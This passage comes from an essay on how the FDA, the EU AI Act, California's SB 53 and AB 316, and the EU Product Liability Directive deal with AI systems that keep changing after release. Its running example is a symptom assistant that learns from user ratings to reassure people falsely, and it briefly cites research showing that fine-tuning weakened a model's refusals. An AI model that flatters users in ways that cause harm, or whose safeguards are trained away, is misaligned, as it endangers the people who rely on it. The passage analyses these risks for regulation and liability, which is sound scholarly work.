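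The FDA deals with gradual change most directly, since the company must compare each version with the original and consider the cumulative effect of its changes. The AI Act is less explicit. Its definition of "substantial modification" refers to "a change" in the singular, which might mean one update. But it measures that change against the initial assessment rather than the previous version, so the better reading is that a year of updates counts together if they change the system in ways the assessment didn't foresee. Article 20 provides some protection even on the narrower reading. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, however gradually the problem arose. That duty doesn't help if the provider fails to notice the problem, or if the system gets steadily worse but still complies.

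The rules for general-purpose models rely on computing power instead, and are easier to avoid in this way. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company that modifies another developer's model should count as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This test would apply to the symptom assistant's company, which retrains another developer's model. If each update used 0.02% of the original compute (an invented figure, and probably a high one), no single update would come close to a third, but together they would pass it after 1,667 updates, or about 347 days. Whether the company counts as a provider therefore depends on whether those updates are treated as one modification or as 1,667 separate ones, and the Commission wrote the guidelines mainly with deliberate, one-off modifications in mind.

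Even if the law counts the updates together, compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a single training pass through a set of harmless examples, which needed a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. The one-third threshold is useful for deciding which companies should document a model, but it can't show whether a learning system is still safe.

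If the original developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model. The developer has to keep its documentation up to date but doesn't start again as the provider of a new model. This saves the developer a lot of paperwork, but it also means that no particular update prompts a new review of the whole model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting up its training. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires the largest developers to explain in a published safety framework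 how they decide when a model has changed enough for a new report.

A developer that updated its model every five hours could therefore choose to compare each version only with the last one, and might never have to publish a second report. It would have to disclose that choice, so critics could object to it, but this is weak protection if every developer finds the same choice convenient. A better rule would require a new report when a model differs by more than a stated amount from the version in the last report. The developer could then update as often as it liked, but only a new report would change the version used for comparison.

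### Who pays when a learned fault causes harm?

Liability law applies once someone has been injured, even if no regulator noticed the change beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, whether or not anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. When courts judge this, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

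Suppose the symptom assistant has learned to reassure people. It tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion, and he dies of a heart attack. Under the older European rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. This would have been a strong defence for the company behind a learning system, since the assistant may have given good advice when it was released. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, including updates, that remained within the manufacturer's control. The company ran the updates, so it could no longer avoid liability by showing that the first version was safe.

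The directive's preamble states more directly that manufacturers who design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So the man's family can get compensation even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame.

The company might still argue that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive includes knowledge that became available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a company that keeps updating its product can't rely on what scientists knew when it was first released. The defence would be weak here anyway, since researchers and OpenAI have shown that training on users' approval can make a model tell people what they want to hear. It would be stronger if the assistant had learned some highly unusual behaviour.

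The family may struggle to prove the defect because the version that gave the advice could be hundreds of updates old by the time they sue. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The outcome is less clear if the company deleted the checkpoint as a matter of routine. The court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect was likely. Keeping old checkpoints would help a company defend itself, though saving 1,752 a year would be expensive.

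These rules also use the idea of substantial modification. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's liability. The preamble also treats a product as newly marketed when continuous learning substantially modifies it. An assistant first sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if learning substantially modifies it after December 2026, and lawyers would have to argue about which of its many updates did so.

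The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property that people don't use purely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The clients of Wilf-Townsend's insurance agent couldn't use it to claim compensation for discrimination, nor could a software firm whose code Composer ruined. Member states have to adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and their laws may differ on some points that matter for learning systems. A country can, under certain conditions, abolish the defence that science couldn't have discovered the defect, so the man's family might win in one country and lose in another on the same facts.

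California's AB 316, a narrower law in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the man had lived in California, the company couldn't have avoided liability simply by showing that the assistant had learned its habit without instructions.

Under AB 316, the company could still argue that the advice didn't cause his death, that he shared the fault, or that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen what the assistant would learn. The last argument is close to the one the law rules out, and a lawyer may try to present the forbidden argument as the permitted one. But foreseeability depends on what the company knew and did. A company that trained on ratings without testing for false reassurance would have to explain why it hadn't considered that risk, instead of blaming the assistant.

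### Regulating products or companies

Wilf-Townsend doubts that rules for finished products will work for models that keep learning. Laws such as SB 53 and parts of the AI Act use training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. That measure becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities later, and so does an audit done before release. Wilf-Townsend thinks that letting each user's copy develop separately could be "the nail in the coffin of model-based approaches to regulation", because there would be at least as many models as users.

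This objection seems too pessimistic about a shared model. The symptom assistant has only one current version, so a regulator can identify it, test it and order the company to withdraw it. Rules based on a product's use also work better for a learning system than rules based on compute, because the assistant remains a medical product however its weights change. And a regulator needs an approved version to measure drift against, even if nobody uses that version any more. The objection is much stronger for private copies, because testing one reveals little about the others.

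Some scholars would regulate the company instead. Such rules, which Wilf-Townsend calls "entity-based", cover a developer's policies and practices, such as how it decides to release a model and what it does after an accident. They suit frequent updates because a company can change a model's weights 1,752 times a year while keeping the same safety procedures. An inspector could ask who has the power to stop an update, whether anyone has used that power, and how long a rollback takes.

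Wilf-Townsend warns that learning could undermine these rules too, if they focus on how a company first develops a model and the important changes come later. This is a reason to extend the rules past release, which is possible as long as the copies run on the company's servers. Another weakness is that a company can comply with a law that covers only procedure and still sell a dangerous assistant. Neither approach can do much if the copies run on users' own computers.

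The FDA's plans combine the two approaches. The agency reviews a particular product, then holds the company to a procedure for changing it. This works because a medical device has a defined purpose, so the company can decide what counts as a failure and test for it. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general chatbot, which people use for purposes as different as preparing tax returns and coping with grief. Both the FDA's rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules depend heavily on what a company intends its product to do, so a general chatbot that nobody markets as a medical product can usually answer the same question about chest pain as a medical device, and learn from the answer's rating, without such a plan.
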